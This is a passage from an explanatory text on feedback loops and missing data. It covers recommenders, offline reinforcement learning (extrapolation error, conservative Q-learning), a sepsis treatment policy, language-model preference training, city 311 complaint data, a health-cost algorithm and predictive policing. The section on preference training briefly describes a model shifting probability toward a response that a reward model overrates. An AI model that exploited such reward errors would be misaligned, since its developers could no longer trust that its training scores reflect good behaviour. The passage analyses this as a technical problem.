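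For example, suppose two films are equally good, and half of the people who see either one on their home page click on it. In a trial with ten people for each film, film A gets six clicks and film B gets four. If the system always shows the film with the higher click rate, the next 1,000 people will probably all see film A. Its measured rate will settle at about the correct 50%, while film B's stays at 40% because nobody sees it again.

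Feedback loops affect testing as well as training. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) explain that new test data also comes only from recommended items, so a test on that data can't reveal what the system has missed. They searched for bias-reduction methods that researchers had tested over repeated rounds of retraining, in simulations or with live users. Of 347 papers, 24 qualified, and 22 of those were about recommenders. Only six of the 22 measured both fairness and performance.

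The review's search covered two main databases and a few additional sources, so it may have missed some work, but the review cites an earlier survey with similar results. Of the 127 studies in that survey, 115 used offline tests that never updated the model. Such tests would miss a problem seen in simulations, where some corrections worked at first and then failed after many rounds of retraining.

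Stoecker and colleagues add that a loop can be useful, since a good film that gets early clicks deserves a larger audience. But it is hard to tell whether a film is popular because of its quality or because the system promoted it. In the example, the click log would look much the same if film A were the better film.

In a more recent simulation, two ways of re-ranking recommendations had lasting benefits when given suitable settings. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran recommenders on four datasets of films, music and products. In each round, the system retrained and gave every simulated user a list of 30 items. The user rated one item picked at random, and the rating was added to the data for the next round. Some algorithms recommended a narrower and more popular set of items as the rounds went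 on. One of the re-ranking methods gives more places to less popular items, and the other matches the mix of popular and obscure items in each user's history.

But the simulated users hardly ever disliked anything. Their ratings averaged 4 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, whichever item they picked, so only about one rating in 2,300 would fall below 3. The researchers chose these numbers to reflect people's tendency to rate what they like. The simulation can therefore show whether recommendations become concentrated on a few items, but not whether a recommender would learn from bad experiences that users didn't report.

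### What a missing dislike or abuse report means

How much a platform can infer from a missing dislike depends on the reporting rate, which here is the share of bad experiences that lead somebody to press the button. The LaunchCast questionnaire provides some evidence on this. Marlin and colleagues asked listeners how often they rated songs, depending on what they thought of them. These are the answers of the 5,400 listeners in their main analysis:

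| Opinion of the song | Rate it often or very often | Never rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 90% | 7% |
| Don't like | 87% | 5% |
| Neutral | 63% | 2% |
| Like | 98% | 0.1% |
| Love | 99% | 0.1% |

According to these answers, a missing rating on LaunchCast was more likely to mean indifference than hatred. But the figures almost certainly overstate how often ordinary users rate songs. The listeners were describing their own habits, had volunteered for the study, and had each already rated at least ten songs. They also had a reason to rate songs they hated, since their ratings influenced what the station played. People may use a dislike button much less if it has no visible effect.

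Suppose a viewer dislikes 30% of the videos they watch and presses the dislike button only for videos they dislike. If they press it for 60% of those videos, the probability that they disliked a video falls from 30% to about 15% when they don't press it. If they press it for only 2%, the probability falls only to 29.6%. A platform that treats a missing dislike as an equal sign of satisfaction in both cases will learn mostly from people who use the button and will misjudge everyone else.

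The size of the audience also matters for abuse reports, because many people can report the same post. If each viewer of an abusive post has a 1% chance of reporting it, a post with 20 viewers has an 82% chance of getting no reports. With 2,000 viewers that chance is practically zero, so the absence of reports would be strong evidence that the post is harmless.

But this holds only if the viewers would object to the post, and a recommender tends to send posts to people who will like them. If the 2,000 viewers are sympathetic to the abuse and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of no reports is 82% again. As the recommender gets better at finding a receptive audience, the reporting rate falls, and the post looks safer while its reach grows. Dividing reports by views doesn't solve this, because the views come from the same receptive audience. Judgments from even a few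 people who did not find the post through the recommender would be more informative than thousands more views without a report.

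## Reinforcement learning and actions nobody tried

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation for the next one, such as a robot's movements or a patient's doses over several days. A film recommender, by contrast, can often treat each choice separately. Researchers call the situation at each step the state, s. In each state the program takes an action, a, and receives a reward, r, a number that scores the immediate result. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

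To compare actions, the program estimates a value function, Q(s, a), which is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1. A common method, Q-learning, repeatedly moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward an update target,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

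where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over every action a′ available there. If a robot earns a reward of 2 and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, then with γ = 0.9 the target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

The 10 is only an estimate, and it may belong to an action the program has never taken. A program that is still acting can take that action and check the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the program can't test anything because it learns from a fixed log of what people or other programs did. People usually use this method because trials would be slow, expensive or dangerous.

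### A maximum over guesses

Suppose the log shows that one action in state s′ is worth 1. Nobody has tried the other ten actions, which are all actually worth 0. A neural network still estimates a value for each of them. Suppose the errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, so the untried action with the highest estimate usually looks better than the one that works.

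The program picks an untried action 82% of the time. Averaged over many such states, its estimate for the chosen action is 1.59, but the action earns only 0.18. Always taking the tried action would earn 1. With a hundred untried actions, the highest estimate averages 2.5, and the program almost never picks the tried action.

The error then spreads to actions that the log covers well. If an earlier action led to s′ with no immediate reward, its update target is 0.9 × 1.59 = 1.43, although its true value is at most 0.9. Even a thousand records of that earlier action don't help, because the error is in the estimated value of the action the program assumes it will take next. The errors add up over a long task. If taking the maximum adds 0.59 at every step and γ is 0.99, the estimates end up about 58 too high.

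Neural networks can make this worse, because raising the estimate for one action also tends to raise it for similar ones. Imagine a robot that stays in one state and earns 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, its usual action is worth 100. If the network's estimate for some untried action is always 5% higher than for the usual one, each update multiplies the usual action's estimate by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and adds 1. Starting from zero, the estimate passes six billion after 500 updates.

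### The same log, with and without trials

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and showed how badly it affected the standard algorithms of the time. They trained a popular algorithm on three kinds of log from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The first contained everything another program had experienced over a million steps of learning, with a lot of random variation in its movements. The second came from a program that was learning at the same time as the algorithm. The third recorded a million steps by a trained expert.

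In all three tests, the program that learned from the log did much worse than the one that had produced it. The second test is the most informative, because both programs ran the same algorithm on the same data and differed only in which one controlled the robot. When the controlling program overrated a movement, it tried the movement and the result went into the data. The other program couldn't test its own overestimates this way, and it fell behind in every run. In the third test, the program learned only from an expert's good examples, but it soon began choosing movements the expert never made, and its value estimates grew out of control.

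Fujimoto and colleagues fixed this by restricting the maximum to actions like those in the log. One network learns which actions are typical in each state and proposes several, and the value function picks among them. In the eleven-action example, this leaves only the tried action, worth 1. They proved that when actions have predictable results and the log contains complete runs, a simple version of the method does at least as well as the policy that made the log. The full method can also do more than imitate. Given a log from an expert who acted at random 30% of the time, it did much better than that expert because it could separate the good actions from the bad.

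The problem also appeared outside robotics. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on Atari video game logs, each generated by a single policy, and found that the methods scored below the policy that had generated the log. A version of the restricted method did best.

### Conservative Q-learning

A program can also keep every action in the maximum but score the poorly known ones lower, an approach called pessimism. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general form,

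pessimistic value = estimated value − penalty

where the penalty is large for actions with little data. With a penalty of 2 on each untried action in the example, one of them needs a guess above 3 to beat the tried action. That happens in about 1.3% of cases, down from 82%.

The difficulty is knowing how large the penalty should be, since a neural network doesn't come with a count of similar cases. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided that calculation by building the pessimism into training. In its main version, conservative Q-learning (CQL) chooses the value function that minimizes the average, over the log, of

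α [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged action)] + ½ [Q(s, logged action) − target]²

The sum runs over all actions in state s. The second part is ordinary Q-learning, which moves the value of each logged action toward its update target. The first part is the penalty, weighted by α. The log of the summed exponentials behaves like a smooth maximum, so minimizing it pushes down hardest on the actions with the highest estimates. An untried action estimated at 1.5 gets about 4.5 times as strong a push as one estimated at 0. The penalty also raises the value of the logged action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the squared error keeps the logged actions near their targets, so most of the downward push falls on the others.

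Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α and some conditions on the training, CQL's predicted value for a policy as a whole is no higher than the policy's true value, though CQL can still overrate a single logged action. They checked the whole-policy result on Hopper by subtracting each policy's true value from the value its algorithm had predicted, so a positive number in the table is an overestimate.

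| Source of the log | CQL | Policy kept close to the log | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy | −7 | 4 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |
| Mixture of policies | −11 | 1,399 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Half-trained policy and expert | −43 | 66 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |

Taking the lowest of several networks' estimates, a common precaution, failed here even with 20 networks. This is probably because all the networks learned from the same log, with the same gaps in its data, so their estimates could all be too high in the same places.

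CQL also produced better policies, especially from logs that combined good and bad behavior. On a Hopper log that mixed random and expert movements, it scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, and the next best method scored 11.1. Its advantage was small on logs from a single policy, and on a Hopper log of only random movements it scored 10.8, slightly below the best alternative.

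Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the settings for many offline methods were chosen through extensive, undocumented trials in the live environment. Offline learning is supposed to do without such trials, and a hospital could not run them, so scores in this field call for some caution.

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) report in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that overestimation remains a problem, with errors accumulating when training uses unlogged actions. They added a second policy that selects actions close to the learned policy's, with high values and little uncertainty, and used those actions during training. This improved several existing methods.

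### What pessimism costs

According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic program can do about as well as any policy that the log covers well, even if the log has little data on other actions. Without pessimism, the same guarantee requires good data on those actions too. The guarantee is of little use if the log contains only poor behavior.

The penalty applies to good and bad untried actions alike. Suppose one of the ten untried actions is really worth 2, twice as much as the tried one. With a penalty of 2, the program picks it at most 16% of the time, because its estimate has to be above 3.

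Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, using two options and a log that covered only one of them. The logged option gave a reward half the time. Under a strong enough penalty, the program always chose the familiar option, however good the other was. A program without a penalty tried the unknown option briefly after training and then kept whichever was better. Over 100 choices, the familiar option yields 50 rewards on average. If the unknown option gives a reward 90% of the time, trying it ten times and then staying with it yields 90 on average, a gain of 40. If it gives a reward only 10% of the time, trying it ten times and then going back yields 46, a loss of 4.

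For harder tasks, Ni and colleagues fitted 100 models of the environment to each log. The models tend to agree where the log has data and disagree elsewhere. The program trains inside them and uses its memory of the current run to adapt once it is acting for real. It stops an imagined run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log, but it doesn't lower the score of an uncertain action. Long imagined runs were essential. With γ = 0.99, the guess at the end of a run keeps 99% of its weight after one step, 53% after 64 steps and less than 1% after 512, so longer runs depend more on the modeled rewards and less on the guess.

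The method came close to the best pessimistic ones on 12 standard robot-movement logs, averaging 80.1 against 83.6, but did much worse in a set of maze tasks, at 28.8 against 64.9. Ni and colleagues then added a penalty to their own method and varied its weight, which isolates the effect of pessimism better than a comparison between unrelated methods. These are the average scores on two sets of robot-movement logs:

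| Weight of the penalty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set (12 logs) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Second set (9 logs) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

A heavy penalty clearly hurt on average, mainly when the log contained poor behavior. But on one log from a half-trained Hopper, adding a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8. The best setting depended on the log, and the researchers found it by testing policies in the real task environment.

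### When optimism about the unknown is right

A program that can act and observe the result should often favor the actions it knows least about. Choosing an action partly to learn about it is called exploration. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error can help such a program, because the program tries actions it overrates and corrects its estimates from the results.

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods do this deliberately. They apply to what mathematicians call a multi-armed bandit, a choice among several options with unknown average payoffs, repeated many times. Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, use the score

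average observed payoff + √(α log T / 2n)

where T is the total number of choices, n is the number of outcomes observed for that option, and α is a constant, here 2, unrelated to the one in CQL. The program always picks the option with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for ignorance, and it shrinks as outcomes come in.

Say a clinic will treat 1,000 patients for a minor complaint. Treatment A has worked for 60% of 100 patients and treatment B for 30% of 5. (30% of 5 isn't a whole number, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) A scores 0.60 + 0.26 = 0.86 and B scores 0.30 + 1.18 = 1.48, so the next patient gets B. If B keeps working 30% of the time, its score drops below A's after 17 more patients, and the clinic goes back to A, returning to B only occasionally. Those 17 patients have about five fewer successes than they would have had with A. If B had been better than A, the clinic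 would have found that out by following the same rule.

The argument holds only if the clinic sees each outcome and can tolerate the bad ones. Leaving five people with a rash for another week may be acceptable, but sending cars down a road to learn whether it's on fire is not.

### When the outcome of a trial goes missing

If patients' reports go missing at random, exploration only gets slower. Mahrooghi and colleagues measure the loss as regret, the total payoff a program gives up by not always choosing the best option. Their upper limit on regret doubles when only a quarter of outcomes are recorded and the rest are missing at random.

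The problem is much worse when failures cause the missing reports. Suppose every patient whose treatment B succeeds reports it, but only a tenth of those whose treatment fails do, because the others stop going to the clinic. The recorded success rate is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07) = 81%. Treatment B now looks better than A, and further trials reinforce the error, as the completed trips did on the commuter's tenth route. The program loses an average of 0.3 successes per patient, so the regret grows in proportion to the number treated.

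Mahrooghi and colleagues show that a second measurement can rescue the estimate, even though the data are missing not at random. Imagine that a nurse checks each patient after two days. For 1,000 patients on treatment B, the clinic has these records:

| Nurse's check | Reported success | Reported failure | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 240 | 14 | 126 |
| Poor | 60 | 56 | 504 |

Let x be the number of unreported successes for each reported one, and y the number of unreported failures for each reported one. If the check has no effect on reporting beyond what the outcome itself explains, the same x and y apply to both rows:

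240x + 14y = 126
60x + 56y = 504

The solution is x = 0 and y = 9. No successes are missing, and each of the 70 reported failures stands for ten real ones, so there were 700 failures and the true success rate is 30%. The clinic worked this out without tracing any missing patients. But the method needs a check whose results differ between successes and failures, since otherwise the two equations carry the same information. The answer will also be wrong if a poor result on the check discourages people from coming back even when the treatment later works.

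Data can be missing about the state as well as the outcome. Wendland and colleagues use missingness-MDPs to model decisions made when some measurements are absent. Their programs learn from a log how often each measurement is missing in each state, then use this to plan. The guarantees don't cover self-censoring, where a measurement's own value affects whether it is missing. The researchers tested the programs on a simulated intensive care unit and on a game in which a predator chases a partly hidden prey.

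The resulting policies were close to the best possible when the assumptions about the gaps were correct, but more data didn't make up for wrong assumptions. In the chase game, the prey's two coordinates always disappear together, and a program that assumed they disappeared independently settled on an incorrect pattern however long the log was. In one self-censoring version of the intensive care task, the estimated pattern still produced a nearly optimal policy, although no theorem guaranteed this. Two popular learning methods that didn't model the gaps did badly in both tasks, even though they had learned the best policy when nothing was missing.

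These results depend on two assumptions that don't hold for hospital records: that the program already knows how each action changes the state, and that the log comes from a policy with some chance of reaching every state.

### A sepsis policy learned from hospital records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. When blood pressure stays too low, doctors give intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors to raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that more than 40% of hospital patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die, and that doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

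Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn a better balance from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, their system, the AI Clinician, divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests a dose of fluid and of vasopressor. Treatments could score between −100 and +100, depending on survival over 90 days. Komorowski and colleagues reported that the system's treatments had a reliably higher average value than the doctors' own. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

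In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged the work. Critics noted that the system recommended treatments that doctors had rarely given. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded to the discussion with further details of their methods.

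A rarely used treatment can look excellent because a few patients happened to survive. Suppose survival scores +100 and death scores −100. A common dose that 85% of 500 patients survive then averages +70. Suppose also that ten rare doses were each given to five patients, and that each has a true survival rate of 80%, or a true average of +60. There is a 98% chance that all five patients survive on at least one of the rare doses, giving it a perfect +100. An optimizer without a penalty for small samples would recommend that dose over the common one, even though the common one is better.

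*A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, a related study, sorted the doses into 25 combinations. With 750 states, that makes 18,750 pairs of state and treatment, many of which would have little data. It also found that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, so a policy that uses them more often has to rely on the small share of records in which they were given. If doctors avoid a dose in a certain kind of patient because they expect it to do harm, the records will contain few cases of that harm.

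Testing such a policy on old records is hard for the same reason. Two days of treatment contain twelve four-hour blocks. If doctors chose the recommended treatment half the time, independently in each block, one patient in 4,096 would have received the whole recommended course, or about four in a group of 17,083. Statisticians can give more weight to patients whose treatment closely matched the policy, much as propensities reweight film ratings, but the estimate then depends on a handful of people.

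The lower mortality among matching patients doesn't show whether the recommendations are good or useless, because sicker patients may get unusual doses. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 800 mild cases have 10% mortality and 200 severe cases have 40%, regardless of dose. If doctors match the recommendation in 70% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones, mortality is 13% among the matches and 21% among the rest. Researchers can adjust for severity, but only as far as the records capture it.

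A pessimistic policy would avoid the rare doses and stay closer to what doctors do. That is safer for the next patient, but it limits what anyone can learn from the records. It also keeps treatment close to existing practice, and Komorowski and colleagues began the project because they thought that practice was harming some patients. Only a careful trial can show whether an unusual dose is better.

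### Language models and responses nobody compared

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give responses like the preferred one. People compare only a tiny fraction of the possible responses to any prompt, but training also changes the probabilities of the rest.

In one approach, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score any response, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. To keep it from drifting too far, developers penalize it for departing from its original probabilities. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to

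original probability × exp(score / β)

where a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Suppose a good response has an original probability of 99% and a correct score of 1. The other 1% belongs to a bad response that nobody compared, which deserves 0 but which the reward model scores at 3. With β = 1, training raises the bad response from 1% to 7%. With β = 0.5 it reaches 36%, and with β = 0.25 it reaches 97%. The restraint slows the drift toward the overrated response, but it can't detect the error.

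Direct preference optimization, another widely used method, does without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model so that the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Here the gap is in the training objective itself, because that ratio says nothing about other responses. Consider a model that starts with a 30% chance of giving the preferred response, 30% of giving the rejected one and 40% of giving something nobody compared:

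| | Preferred | Rejected | Never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Result 1 | 57.1% | 2.9% | 40% |
| Result 2 | 20% | 1% | 79% |

Both results make the preferred response 20 times as likely as the rejected one, so the method rates them equally. But in the second, the preferred response is less likely than before, and most of the probability has gone to responses that no human judged.

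Pessimistic variants address both problems. With a reward model, developers can subtract a penalty for uncertainty, for example by training several reward models and lowering the score where they disagree. If the penalty takes 3 points off the uncompared response above, its probability with β = 0.5 falls from 36% to about 0.1%. This works only if the models disagree, and Kumar and colleagues' 20 networks show that models trained on the same data can share an error. With direct preference optimization, developers can add a term that rewards a high probability for the preferred response itself. That term favors the first result over the second without estimating how good the uncompared responses are.

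As in robotics, the drawback is that some uncompared responses are better than anything in the data. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that too much pessimism is especially wasteful when a model will go on learning after its offline training. They cite evidence that later reinforcement learning of language models mostly changes how often a model uses behaviors it already has, and doesn't reliably discover new ones. If offline training leaves a good response with a probability of one in a million, a later stage that samples 10,000 responses has only about a 1% chance of producing it. At one in a thousand, the model would almost certainly produce it, and a human or an automatic test could then evaluate it.

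## Public services that read few complaints or low spending as low need

Unlike a program learning from a fixed log, a city repair department can check its guesses by sending an inspector to any street. But inspections cost money, so cities rely heavily on residents' complaints. In many North American cities, people report potholes and fallen trees through 311, a service for non-emergency requests. New York's 311 service receives over 3 million reports a year, according to *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022).

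A scheduler that sends crews where complaints are most numerous treats a neighborhood with few complaints as well kept. But the number of complaints depends on both how many faults there are and how readily people report them, and either can change without the other. After Boston launched a redesigned 311 app in August 2015, requests from Jamaica Plain, a relatively young and educated neighborhood, rose by 234.5%, compared with 82.3% citywide, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems*. Conditions there probably had not become three times as bad, so at least some of the increase likely came from residents reporting faults more readily.

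The same article compares residents' reports with a vehicle's laser and camera scan of Jamaica Plain's streets. Of 1,000 sampled reports, only 79 had a detected defect within 50 meters. Timing and defect type explain much of this mismatch, because the reports covered 14 years while the scan was a snapshot, and 64% of the detected defects were cracks, which residents seldom report. The article also reports that 99% of the detected defects had no resident report nearby. If that figure also comes from the sample of 1,000 out of 187,408 reports, most defects would have had no match even if residents had reported them.

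### Boston's Street Bump

In 2011 and 2012, Boston developed an app called Street Bump to find bad roads without waiting for complaints. The app used a phone's motion sensor and GPS to record bumps while the owner drove. But it would record few bumps on a street where few drivers had smartphones, however rough the street was.

Kate Crawford, then a visiting professor at MIT, made this point in a talk that Reich (2013) described in *Street Bumps, Big Data, and Educational Inequality*. She warned that wealthy areas with young people might get more attention than areas with older residents. Later accounts presented this as something that had happened. Gent, in *Beware of the gaps in Big Data*, wrote that the system had reported a disproportionate number of potholes in wealthier neighborhoods, and the Rita Allen Foundation's *Confronting the Data Dilemma* gives much the same account.

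According to a White House report, *Big Data* (2014), however, the developers spotted the problem before the launch and gave the app first to city road inspectors, who cover all parts of Boston equally. Data from the public later supplemented the inspectors' data. This account rests on one interview with the project's former manager, who had an interest in presenting the project well, but it is the most direct record of what happened. The City of Boston's *Street Bump* page contains no mention of bias toward wealthy areas and no results by neighborhood. The warning about bias is therefore well founded, but there is little evidence that the bias misdirected any repairs.

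The city's page does say that the app exposed a gap in the complaints. Residents complained mostly about potholes, but sunken manhole covers were four times as common. The city and the utility companies then fixed 1,250 of the worst covers.

### Telling few faults from few reports

Liu and colleagues proved that if a city discards repeat reports of the same fault, complaints alone can't show whether a neighborhood has few faults or residents who are reluctant to report them. Their method uses the first report to establish that a fault exists and later ones to estimate how readily people nearby report it.

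In their model, a fault appears at an unknown time and lasts until somebody fixes it or the city stops logging reports about it. Meanwhile, reports arrive independently at an average of λ a day, following a Poisson process, the same kind of model that HERE used for cars on a road. The average wait for a first report is 1/λ days. For a fault that lasts T days, the reporting rate, or the chance that it enters the record at all, is

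reporting rate = 1 − e^(−λT)

To estimate λ, the researchers start a clock for each fault at its first report. They stop it when the city inspects or works on the fault, or after a fixed maximum, which was 100 days in their main analysis. Then

λ = total repeat reports / total days on the clocks

Suppose 100 faults occur in each of two districts and each lasts 20 days. People in the north report a fault three times as readily as people in the south. On average, the figures would be:

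| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| True λ (reports per fault per day) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Reports received | 300 | 100 |
| Faults with at least one report | 95 | 63 |
| Repeat reports | 205 | 37 |
| Days on the clocks | 1,367 | 736 |
| Estimated λ | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A scheduler that assigns crews by number of reports sends three-quarters of them to the north, although the districts have the same number of faults. The estimates in the last row use only figures the city has, and they match the true values. If the city also knows that faults last 20 days, it can work out that the south's reporting rate is 63%. It can then estimate from the 63 faults on record there that the south has about 100 in all.

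The estimate depends on when counting starts and stops. Counting the first report would raise the south's estimate to 0.14, almost three times too high, because every fault on record has at least one report. Stopping just before the second report would always give zero repeats. The city may inspect a fault sooner because several people have already reported it, but Liu and colleagues proved that this doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the stopping time depends on λ only through the reports received so far.

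### Street trees in New York

The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New York's parks department received between June 2017 and June 2020. The department inspects about 63% of requests and identifies repeats only among those. After removing unusable records and repeat calls from the same person, the researchers had 81,638 incidents.

A simple count of reports per incident would have misled them. Incidents in Manhattan drew an average of 1.12 reports and those in Queens drew 1.31, which makes Queens look like the readier reporter. But the median wait for an inspection was about two days in Manhattan and five and a half in Queens, so Manhattan residents had less time to send repeats. Once the researchers allowed for time and for the type of problem, Manhattan's λ was about twice that of Queens. These are the estimated average waits for a first report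 about an average-sized tree:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots damaging a sewer or sidewalk | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The differences were larger between smaller areas, with some neighborhoods reporting three times as quickly as others. Areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents tended to report faster, though each factor had a modest association on its own. For example, a one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of the population went with a 5.8% higher reporting rate (λ). Data from 949,352 street and water requests in Chicago also showed large differences between neighborhoods, but some demographic patterns differed.

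Slow reporting caused only part of the delay. The city resolved the most dangerous tree problems in Manhattan within 2 days after they occurred, compared with 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly but the city resolved them slowly, so encouraging more reports there would do little. Liu and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to areas with low reporting rates (λ) without waiting for complaints, and ranking jobs by when the problem probably began instead of when someone first reported it. The parks department was considering both changes.

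Tropical Storm Isaias provided a test because it damaged many trees at a known time. It hit New York on August 4, 2020, and the department received 15,266 requests that day, up from about 200 on a normal day. When the researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The estimates are therefore good enough to compare kinds of problem and place, but of little use for working out when a particular branch fell.

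The method assumes that people report a fault independently of each other. This is reasonable for a fallen tree that strangers walk past, but less so for bed bugs in an apartment or food poisoning after a dinner, where the people affected are likely to talk and one may report for all. The method also uses only faults that somebody reported. If half of the south's faults were in alleys where nobody reports faults, every repeat report would come from the other half, and λ would describe only that half.

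### Checking complaints against inspections

Heating failures are a harder case because tenants in a cold building may well talk to each other. Heating and hot water account for 35.9% of New York's 311 complaints. Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* that the city conducts most building inspections in response to complaints. An unreported failure is therefore also less likely to appear in inspection records, so those records can't serve as an independent check.

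Inspections that follow a fixed schedule can reveal problems even where few residents complain. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million inspection ratings for streets, parks, rodents, food and consumer businesses. They removed inspections that complaints had probably triggered. For rodents, they kept only inspections from weeks when inspectors had visited many buildings in the same area.

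They then trained one model on complaints alone and another on both complaints and ratings. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and what happened later, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| | Complaints only | Complaints and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting future complaints | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Predicting inspectors' ratings | 0.10 | 0.53 |

A city that judged the models by how well they forecast complaints would choose the first one, which gives almost no information about the condition of the streets. Among neighborhoods in equally good condition, those with higher incomes and more white residents again complained more. But the ratings covered only 5 of the 139 types of complaint. The model's estimates for the rest depend on people reporting them much as they report those five, which seems doubtful for something like noise.

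Such corrections matter more as cities automate their complaint systems. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to classify New York's complaints, draws on the repeat-report method to measure how readily each neighborhood reports problems.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Low spending can hide need as effectively as a lack of complaints. US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs, and many choose those patients with commercial software. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used program at a large academic hospital. The software used insurance data, without race, to predict the cost of each patient's care. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost as candidates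 for the extra help.

The researchers compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients with their medical records. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Around the cutoff, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The disparity arose because unequal access to care led the health system to spend less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses.

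Suppose two patients are equally ill and full treatment for either would cost $10,000 a year. The first gets all of it, but the second lives far from a clinic, can't take time off work, and gets only 60%. A perfect forecast of costs would be $10,000 for the first patient and $6,000 for the second, so a program that gives extra help to patients with forecasts above $8,000 would help only the first. In effect, the program counts any care that a patient needed but didn't get as zero.

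To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the bias. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until no such swap was possible. The Black share of patients selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The true gap could be larger, because they measured need by the number of chronic conditions on record, and patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

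The researchers shared the results with the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The two teams then tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. That version cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

### Predictive policing in Oakland

Police records depend on where officers go, just as a hospital's cost records depend on who gets care. Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen, and police then patrol those places. PredPol, one of the best-known products, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks so that each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. Some offenses, such as drug use, are rarely recorded unless an officer sees them, so a district without patrols produces few records of them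 and appears safe.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. But the researchers estimated from a national health survey and census data that drug use was fairly even across Oakland. They ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates.

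They then assumed that officers sent to a location would find 20% more crime there, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm became increasingly confident that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

This was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) notes that it used no actual PredPol predictions. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary by one of the researchers, acknowledges that the estimate of where drug crimes happen assumes people commit them where they live. Open-air dealing might justify some of the concentration of arrests, but hardly a 200-fold difference.

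### The urn model

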